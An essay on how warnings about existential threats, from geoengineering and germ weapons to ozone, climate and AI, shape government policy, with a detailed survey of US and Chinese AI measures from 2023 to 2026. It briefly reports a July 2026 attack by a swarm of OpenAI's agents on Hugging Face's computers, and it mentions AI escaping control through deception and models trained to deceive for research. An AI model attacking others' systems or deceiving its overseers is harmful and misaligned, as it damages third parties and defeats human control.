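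Kabbej calls this work a preliminary scan, so it can't show how common such language is. In *Scientific models versus power politics*, Corry, McLaren and Kornbech (2024) asked security professionals about solar geoengineering through eight workshops and interviews with 19 more people, most of them specialists on the Arctic. Climate scientists tend to describe the technology as a global public good that would reduce risk and that more research would help them understand. The security professionals saw it as a way for one country to gain leverage over others and as a source of distrust that could escalate, and they expected research on it to feed disinformation. They were reacting to a technology that nobody had deployed, so the study shows how they think, not what their governments would do. But Möller and Young found a similar pattern in US congressional hearings, where members often asked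 whether rival countries were studying solar geoengineering rather than whether it would help the climate.

In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall worries that governments would feel less pressure to cut emissions once the spraying began. The gases would go on building up while the particles masked their effect. If a war or a pandemic then stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar within years. As with nuclear weapons, each government could leave the problem to the next.

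So far the warning has led to research funding and a few companies, but no government has started to cool the planet. Fear has also slowed geoengineering. Harvard University abandoned a planned outdoor experiment in 2024 after years of objections, and Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, partly because of a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails.

### Leaders who assume humanity has unlimited time

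Sears's theory blames rivalry between great powers for most failures. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on that rivalry. They argue that calling a danger existential implies humanity's time may run out, while modern politics assumes it won't, because a system of sovereign states only makes sense if states can expect to go on indefinitely. Taking the warning literally therefore means questioning the system that gives leaders their authority. Leaders respond by "eternalizing" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this in the 1940s debates about atomic energy and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

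The climate negotiations are a good test because the Cold War was ending and the great powers had less reason than usual to fear one another. If rivalry were the main obstacle, governments should have agreed to strong limits, but the treaty they signed in 1992 set no binding ones. This counts somewhat against Sears, but cost explains the result at least as well, since the American government openly worried that limits would hurt its economy.

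The ozone case fits Uchaev and Kvartalnov's theory better than it first appears to. The same governments, in the same years, accepted strict limits on CFCs, but they could do so without believing that humanity might end, because they saw a pollution problem that could be solved at a price. If this is the right lesson, leaders may find the most alarming version of a warning the hardest to act on.

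The theory is difficult to test further, because a leader who privately dismisses a warning will behave the same way as one who believes it but won't make the sacrifices it calls for. Warnings about superintelligence often include a date only a few years away, which should make it harder to treat the danger as permanent and bearable. Leaders could still treat it that way one AI system at a time, like the companies on Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder.

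### What made restraint possible

The table compares the cases, with the biodefense boom as a separate row because it had a different enemy and a different result.

| Case | Named threat | Who had to accept the claim | Cost of restraint | Could others detect cheating? | What happened to the feared technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Germ weapons themselves | Nixon, then Soviet leaders | Low for a nuclear power | Hardly | The US stopped; the Soviet Union secretly expanded |
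| Bioterrorism after 2001 | Terrorists with germs | US Congress and president | Seemed high after the attacks | Hardly | Defensive work with dangerous microbes grew severalfold |
| Ozone | CFCs | A few governments and chemical companies | Low, with substitutes available | Yes, by sampling the air | Almost disappeared |
| Climate change | Warming, and later rival states | Nearly all governments and energy users | High | Largely, for fossil fuels | Emissions rose, and interest in geoengineering grew |

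Detection matters most when a government has much to lose from being cheated. Suppose holding back spares a country harm worth *b* but means giving up something worth *c*, and there is a chance *u* that a rival cheats unnoticed and does it harm worth *r*. Holding back is worthwhile if *b* is greater than *c* + *ur*. For ozone, *r* was close to zero. Nixon could sign a treaty without inspectors because he didn't think Soviet germ weapons would give Moscow much of an advantage. He was wrong about *u*, but his decision didn't depend on it. If *b* exceeds *c* by 10, a government can accept up to a 50 percent chance of undetected cheating when *r* is 20, but only 1 percent when *r* is 1,000.

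AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, just as only a few could make CFCs in quantity. Outsiders can find the largest data centers by their size and power use, which they couldn't do with a Soviet vaccine plant, but they can't tell from outside what the computers are working on. A ban on the most advanced systems would also let companies keep selling simpler ones, much as DuPont went on selling refrigerants, though nobody knows how much of their profit they would keep.

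AI falls far short of the other conditions. Companies and governments expect enormous gains from it, so *c* is high. If they also believe that superintelligence would decide who holds power, *r* is enormous, and they will demand more certainty about their rivals than anyone can currently offer. No one has produced an equivalent of the Antarctic measurements, which showed in a single graph that the harm had already begun. An early agreement would avoid the kind of lock-in that followed the bomb. But Rabitz, a political scientist, argues that early agreements are the hardest to reach, because governments are uncertain about a new technology and some have much more of it than others.

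Nixon's description of germs as potentially uncontrollable is the most promising precedent for AI. A government that thought superintelligence equally hard to control would raise its estimate of *b* and lower its estimate of *r*, because a rival's success would look less like a victory. But biological weapons had little military use and no commercial value, and Nixon could draw on 25 years of American research into them.

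An AI treaty would face the same problem as biodefense. AI safety researchers need to study dangerous systems, and some deliberately train models to deceive people to learn how to detect deception. A treaty would have to permit some of this work, and an inspector would struggle to tell from the work alone whether a laboratory was studying a dangerous ability or trying to acquire it.

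## What governments did after the warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

No government has responded to the warnings about AI with anything like the Montreal Protocol. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, adopted modest safety rules in 2023 and withdrew them in January 2025. Since then its officials have talked much more about beating China than about keeping AI under control. This is roughly what one would expect if warnings accelerate AI, but also if they had little effect and a new president disliked regulation.

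### Rules after the letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to stop for six months. It also called for an AI regulator, tracking of the largest stocks of computing power, outside audits, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Nearly 32,000 people have signed the letter, but no laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one.

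The signatories of the May extinction statement asked for much less. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk "a global priority" but proposes no specific measures, which probably made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and needed to make the same effort over AI. The request was so general that a government could respond by banning the training of advanced systems, paying for research or giving a speech.

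Britain responded early. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the same three companies a few days before the statement came out, and his office later listed existential threats among the subjects they discussed. In November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but committed to little beyond further talks. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute, whose staff test new models for dangerous abilities but can't stop a company from releasing one.

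In January 2023, before the pause letter, China began requiring companies to label AI-generated images and sound that could mislead people. In August it added rules for public chatbots, under which companies must submit many of these services for a security review and keep them from producing content that could undermine the state. Officials published the first draft of the chatbot rules about three weeks after the pause letter, but they had developed it from the earlier rules, and it had much more to do with censorship than with losing control of AI. In the final version they softened several requirements and exempted AI that companies do not offer to the public.

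In the United States, seven companies promised President Biden in July 2023 that they would test their models before releasing them. On October 30 he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose systems that could seriously endanger security or public health. The definition's examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. Ten years earlier, few people outside a small group of researchers had taken the last of these risks seriously.

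Companies that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model had to tell the government how they trained it and what their safety tests had found. No company had publicly reported using that many, so at first the rule restricted nobody. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare it to the reporting that regulators already expect from drug companies and aircraft makers, and think a government could justify it without securitizing AI. Biden nevertheless based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry.

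Parts of Biden's executive order were meant to speed up AI development. He wrote that the pace of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and he wanted to attract foreign AI researchers and help small developers compete.

The letters were probably one of several influences on Biden, though it is hard to tell how much they mattered. Bruce Reed, the aide who led the work, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Biden had also met AI researchers that June.

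### Labeling the language of threat and risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages in 25 American texts with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They took some codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading.

One study compares Biden's order most closely with the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the labels in the report and 1.60 percent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Across all 25 texts, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" only once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

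These counts support the idea that people who describe AI as a risk tend to ask for rules, while those who describe an enemy tend to think about weapons. They don't show that the first kind of talk leads to the second, because a commission on national security will discuss armies whatever it thinks of AI. A report by Congress's research service had an even higher share for "militarization", 43.7 percent, but its subject was AI and national security.

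The study also can't show that the warnings of 2023 pushed officials toward rivalry, because the commission published its report more than three years earlier. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that the president's party mattered, since most of the texts that emphasized threats came from Trump's first term. They called this inconclusive, partly because Trump signed an order in 2020 that used the milder language of risk. They also chose the texts themselves and don't report checking whether another reader would have labeled the passages the same way. But the commission's report does show that official advisers were describing AI as a contest with China by 2019.

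### The turn to rivalry

Biden's officials acted on that view too. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they restricted sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to hold back its military. In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum on using AI for national security, and in his last week in office he ordered agencies to offer federal land for large AI data centers.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), approved by all 12 commissioners, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders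 before anyone else's. The rating system is based on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make companies report their safety tests, so the same law could also have helped them build faster.

The commissioners did not mention losing control of AGI in this recommendation, although they defined it as able to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". Their introduction lists AI with batteries and aviation among the industries that China subsidizes, which is weak evidence that China is racing to build AGI. The proposal did not persuade Congress to act quickly. Axios (2025) reported that the commission was still pressing for it in February 2025, even though both parties wanted to outcompete China.

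Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI the official goal.

On February 11 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit where Vance had spoken. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not deal with bias or free speech. Its staff kept testing models, so the new name is weak evidence that Britain had begun racing to develop AI. In January the government had promised to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, but it presented this mainly as a way to grow the economy. It had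 also promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models but had not yet introduced them.

In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the job of testing models for dangers to national security.

### What the companies asked for

Trump had ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and companies sent in proposals for it in March 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. OpenAI used the rivalry to support requests it also had business reasons to make. It asked for protection from state AI laws, and it described the freedom to train on copyrighted books and articles as a matter of national security.

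Anthropic's proposal was more mixed. The company expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked the government to test models for dangerous abilities and tighten limits on chip exports. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new electricity for AI by 2027, about as much as 50 large nuclear reactors produce. Anthropic thus used warnings about powerful AI to support both safety tests and much more computing.

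Trump's officials published the plan, *Winning the Race*, in July. Most of its roughly 90 measures were meant to speed up AI development, for example by easing permits for data centers. But it also included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and stricter screening of DNA orders, which protects other countries too.

The argument that the United States was racing China did not persuade every audience. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Many Republican governors had opposed it, and several senators wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians from misuse of AI. In the terms of securitization theory, the House accepted the attempt to treat AI as a security matter, but the Senate did not.

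Trump then bypassed Congress by signing an order against state AI laws in December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He justified the order by the need for American security and "dominance across many domains". It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Trump's closest equivalent to the commission's AGI program is the Genesis Mission, which he launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one AI system for research. In the order, Trump describes a race for global dominance in technology and compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission is less ambitious than that comparison suggests, because the department is looking for faster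 discoveries in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, with help from private companies, and the order does not set AGI as a goal. But the mission gives government scientists more access to AI and gives AI companies a large customer, so it probably speeds up AI development somewhat.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute had published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed it would be safe. About 134,000 people have signed it, more than four times as many as signed the pause letter. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission, he did not mention the statement or the danger it described.

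### Trump's "hoax" and the company leaders who wanted to slow down

In June 2026 Trump signed his fullest order on AI safety, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get access. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on how well they can hack computers. Trump's order is voluntary and concentrates on cyberattacks, whereas Biden had required reports and named three dangers. The new order also rules out its use to create a licensing system.

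In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei cited the attack in a September 12 essay calling for slower development, and worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Companies that were simply exploiting the race would not be expected to ask for slower development, as these two leading competitors did.

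Trump responded on September 14 by calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He blamed opposition to AI and data centers on a conspiracy, and said it pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

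Trump, whose agreement mattered most, rejected outright the idea that AI could destroy humanity, so that fear can hardly have led him to speed up its development. He did accept that AI was enormously powerful, so his response looks like that of an investor who believes a warning's claims about power and ignores the rest. But he had plenty of other sources for his belief in AI's power, including the executives who visited him.

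Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, but his government had already acted against Anthropic. It had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. Trump said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September. The Chinese and American governments each saw the other as the obstacle to cooperation on AI safety, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). Trump didn't expect the meeting to produce joint guardrails. He wrote that both he and China wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

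Public opinion worried Trump more. Republican and Democratic communities were fighting data centers, and midterm elections were five weeks away when he brought technology executives to the White House on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Brockman and the heads of Google and Nvidia. They promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that Congress will later make the steps law.

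The pause letter had asked for audits, so the accord was a small success for the people who warned about AI. But the accord doesn't limit what a company may build, and Trump promised on the same day to support a rapid expansion of data centers (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

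On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to make sure the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the treasury secretary. Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", making a brand of a term that people who feared AI had used for years to mean something nobody could yet control.

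The choice of Clayton matters more than the name. Early in 2025 Leicht saw little sign that security agencies were taking charge of AI. By late 2026 one intelligence official was leading the task force and another was deciding which models the government should examine. Bigo's theory would predict this quiet change, in which an issue becomes a security matter because security professionals handle it. But private companies still own the models, and the task force must also consult consumers and religious groups.

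### Guardrails and chips

After the elections, in which Democrats did well, Trump softened a little, saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Almost any limit could fail that test, because nobody can show in advance how far it would set the United States back.

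Ten days later, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed strong regulation that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Xi asked the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they agreed to establish some basic guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. If so, this was a change from September. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasized their disagreement, and neither president has spelled out what they agreed to, so the agreement does not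 yet restrain anyone.

Xi's appeal is evidence only of what China says in public, and a country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in asking the leading country to cooperate. Still, the appeal fits poorly with the claim that China would never discuss limits.

On the same day, November 19, a new American chip rule took effect. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers abroad, which let them use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

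This may be the strongest restriction any government has put on AI since 2023, and it applies to a rival. Aschenbrenner would want the United States to use the longer lead to make AI safe, but Trump did not suggest that he would do so.

### Warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

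The plaintiffs are asking a judge for a drastic measure under ordinary law, which the judge can grant without the president's agreement. If they win, the founders' warnings will have slowed AI in a way the founders presumably did not intend. Even if they lose, company lawyers now have a reason to tell executives to keep their fears private, so the public may hear fewer warnings from the people who know the most about unreleased systems.

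### A limit that companies could measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun discussing their own limits. On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that the two men suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

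Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that came next. The perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Larger models trained on more text usually score lower, so laboratories could agree not to go below a certain score.

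A limit on perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to a model can calculate the number with little computation, whereas people would argue over what counts as "dangerous" or "superhuman." Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures on December 4 and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Laboratories also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks and can make them much more useful without making them better at predicting text. Kaplan therefore expects that such a limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, much as manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons.

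A few large companies might agree on a better measure, but Trump's main objection would remain, because an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

### Sorting the measures

The table sets out the main measures with the danger that officials named and the reason they gave for acting.

| Measure | Danger named | Reason given | Likely effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI escaping control | Safety and American leadership | Slowed it slightly, if at all |
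| Britain's AI institute, 2023, renamed 2025 | Catastrophic harm, then mainly security threats | Understanding serious risks | Little |
| AGI program, proposed November 2024 | China's rise | Reaching AGI first | Would speed it up |
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Rules that hold companies back | American dominance | Removed a weak brake |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Losing a technology race | Faster scientific discovery | Probably speeds it up |
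| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Conflicting state rules | Security and dominance | Removes possible brakes |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Security and dominance | Little, because it is voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Public fear of AI | Self-policing | Little, but the data center expansion speeds it up |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Losing the lead | Keeping America first | Unclear, probably speeds it up |
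| Chip rule, November 2026 | Chinese access to American chips | National security | Slows China |

Officials mostly asked for tests and reports when they named AI itself as the danger, but when they named a rival, they supported faster building, removed rules or blocked chip sales. No American measure in the table requires a company to stop training a model.

### Reasons and causes

The reasons officials give for a policy are meant to win support, and the officials might have acted the same way without them. In December 2025, Trump called AI vital to national dominance, and the same month he agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. A president moved mainly by fear of China would probably have refused, so the industry's commercial interests seem to have mattered at least as much.

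American officials restricted chip sales to China before ChatGPT was released, and their advisers were writing about an AI contest with China in 2019, so the letters of 2023 can't have created the rivalry. The letters might still have strengthened it by convincing officials that AI was more powerful than they had thought. The clearest evidence on that point is a May 2025 interview in which Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one version of it, a race between the United States and China ends with AI killing nearly everyone. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too, and whether Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI if it didn't.

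Vance read a warning about AI and responded with a warning about China. Critics of security framing describe this kind of shift in what is to be protected. But in Paris, two months before the scenario appeared, he had already argued against heavy regulation. He probably feared China before he read the warning, and it didn't overcome that fear, so it changed his policy very little.

There is better evidence that the measures against China sped up its efforts to build its own chip industry. In May 2024, 19 months after the first American chip restrictions, China created a state fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for the industry. It had started similar funds in 2014 and 2019, so it would have spent a good deal anyway, but the restrictions gave it a strong reason to spend more. If Chinese chips eventually catch up, American policy will have slowed Chinese AI for some years and then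 made it harder to restrain. This effect comes from national framing, and officials could have produced it without ever hearing that AI might end humanity.

The change of president explains much of what happened to the safety rules. A Democratic successor would probably have kept Biden's order and might have strengthened it, while still offering federal land for data centers and restricting chip exports. The United States would then have had more safety tests, but its rivalry with China would have been about the same, and private companies would still have paid for most of the computing.

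## Other ways to warn about AI

Talk of a rival has usually accompanied faster development, and several scholars conclude that people who fear AI should describe the danger without appealing to national survival. Each of their proposals removes some reasons to race but gives up a benefit that emergency language can offer.

### Rules with a margin for error

The idea of riskification comes from Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), an article about climate change. Other scholars had noticed governments taking exceptional measures against merely possible dangers and then making them permanent. They concluded that risk was becoming the new security. Corry answered that risk and security work differently, since managing a risk means changing the conditions that make harm possible.

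Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend moving AI policy in this direction. Officials could then act on a danger that doesn't threaten anyone's survival, weigh it alongside social and economic effects, and plan for decades instead of declaring an emergency. They would rely heavily on safety margins. Engineers who expect a bridge to carry 100 trucks design it to hold several hundred, because their estimate may be wrong. Similarly, if experts think a model becomes dangerous once it can do 80 percent of a harmful task, a regulator might require extra safeguards at 50 percent.

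Standing rules give rivals less reason to race because they aren't directed at an enemy, and a government loses little if its rival adopts them too. They also weaken the case for founding a careful company, since the same limits would apply to careless ones. But opponents can still say that any rule helps the other side. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style regulations. Some defenders of risk management now appeal to competition too. Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) presents risk management as a core part of a competitive national strategy. This may win over officials who would otherwise ignore risk, but it leaves them thinking that there is a race to win.

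Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells admit that risk framing can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. They also think governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability. Those who most fear superintelligence want controls at least that strict, so risk framing may not be enough for them.

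### Treating AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything as factories and laws adapted. They think countries have little reason to race to adopt AI carelessly, because most of the accidents would happen at home. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and fear of accidents held back nuclear power in many places.

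Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this comparison leaves out military AI, and Aschenbrenner expects countries to race for military advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that American talk of a race is mostly about building models, and they saw no matching rush to use AI recklessly. This distinction is useful, but the race to build models is the most worrying kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. Such policies rely on one barrier, which fails if someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model. They prefer resilience, which spreads defenses across society. Software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, and governments can protect whistleblowers, fund research on risks and build early warning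 systems. They think most of these measures would help however AI develops. But they concede that some, such as encouraging companies to release open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which calls a measure more extraordinary the more it targets harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A presidential order forbidding a company to release a model because terrorists might misuse it would do all three.

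In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations loosened the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This shows that governments can misjudge a technology, but encryption can't act on its own, and nobody thought it might kill everyone.

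If governments took this advice, they would have less reason to start a secret national project, and investors would hear fewer promises of superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help people adopt AI, for example by training workers and opening up public data. Wider adoption would give companies more revenue to spend on better models, so this approach could also speed up AI development.

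They rank catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing something its makers didn't intend, as by far the most speculative danger. They argue that organizations would test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, and would notice if it lacked common sense. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this, because it suggests that a leading company can lose track of what its agents are doing before anyone has deliberately given them a major role. The attack also somewhat supports their advice on resilience, since stronger defenses at the target would help against both human and machine attackers.

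*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that the United States and the West must keep control of AI's direction because AI is not normal. A reader can therefore support the same defensive measures and still want to win an AI race.

### Keeping AI civilian

Leicht is concerned more with who makes decisions about AI than with whether it is a normal technology. Leicht suggested in 2025 that three groups could together keep the military and intelligence agencies from taking control of it: technology investors who don't want the state to protect established companies, isolationists who oppose arms races, and safety advocates, including some leading laboratories. Legislators would then regulate AI as a civilian technology in a debate the public could follow, though the armed forces could still buy some of it.

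Leicht accepts that this would mean more chaos, with no assurance that responsible officials were in charge and without the military deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. Commercial competition would not slow. The coalition would also be fragile, because investors who want less regulation and safety advocates who want more agree on little besides keeping the military out. By late 2026 intelligence officials were already leading the American task force and choosing which models the government should examine, so the coalition would now have to reverse their involvement as well as prevent more of it.

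### Returning AI to open debate

Wæver used "desecuritization" to mean no longer treating an issue as a security threat. He warned that officials can use security claims to expand their power. In his 1995 essay, he suggested that people might do better to treat pollution as an economic question, because companies and voters already know how to argue about costs.

He also discussed West Germany's policy of détente with the communist East. By accepting existing borders, West Germany made the eastern governments feel safer, which weakened their excuse for suppressing dissent. A government may therefore be able to help desecuritize an issue in a rival country by giving the rival less to fear. American officials who want China to discuss AI more openly might begin by dropping talk of dominance, though nobody knows how Chinese leaders would respond.

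E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* argues that security language has left climate change to states pursuing their national interests, and that civil society should take up the argument again. It admits that scholars have said little about how desecuritization, or no longer treating an issue as a security threat, would work in practice.

The American government could let a civilian regulator, instead of the director of the National Security Agency, decide which AI models to examine. It could publish test results, apart from details that would help an attacker, and ask Congress to set the limits. This would make a secret crash program harder to start, but open debate is slow and can also favor faster AI development. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws despite warnings about China, while California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after an ordinary lobbying campaign. Leicht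 adds that governments find it hard to give up secrecy once they have signed defense contracts, created a budget and classified information, so desecuritization probably gets harder every year.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, from the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated systems, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to treating AGI as inevitable. They argue that if everyone assumes AGI is coming, people stop asking which systems they want and ask only how to make AGI safe. This challenges the founders' reasoning, because nobody needs to build AGI before a careless rival does if people can still decide not to build it.

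Loi and colleagues also distrust calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future lives, because the result outweighs any present concern. They are right that estimates of that chance are mostly personal judgments. But the argument for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on counting future people. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

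They recommend that governments assess how AI systems affect people's basic rights, involve those people in the assessment, and test systems where people use them. In their work on German and Swiss elections, they found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation failed to recognize and protect regional candidates. They think such work can also reduce long-term danger, because violations of rights weaken democracies, and weak democracies may fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. The argument is plausible, but the work is slow and would do little about a dangerous model that a company plans to release next month.

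### Seeking safety with a rival

Common security means that states seek safety with their rivals instead of against them. NATO protects its members against outsiders, while a common security arrangement would include those outsiders. The idea became well known in 1982 through an independent commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, which argued that in a nuclear age neither side could make itself safe by making the other less safe. Lewis-Jones revives it for nuclear weapons.

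Lewis-Jones also argues that governments resist because states need a stable sense of identity as well as physical safety, and a long rivalry can give them that identity. A country that has seen itself for decades as a nuclear power facing a dangerous enemy may find disarmament more unsettling than the risk of war. Americans who believe their country must lead in AI may feel the same about sharing the lead. Lewis-Jones therefore thinks efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if governments come to see them as part of their own national security.

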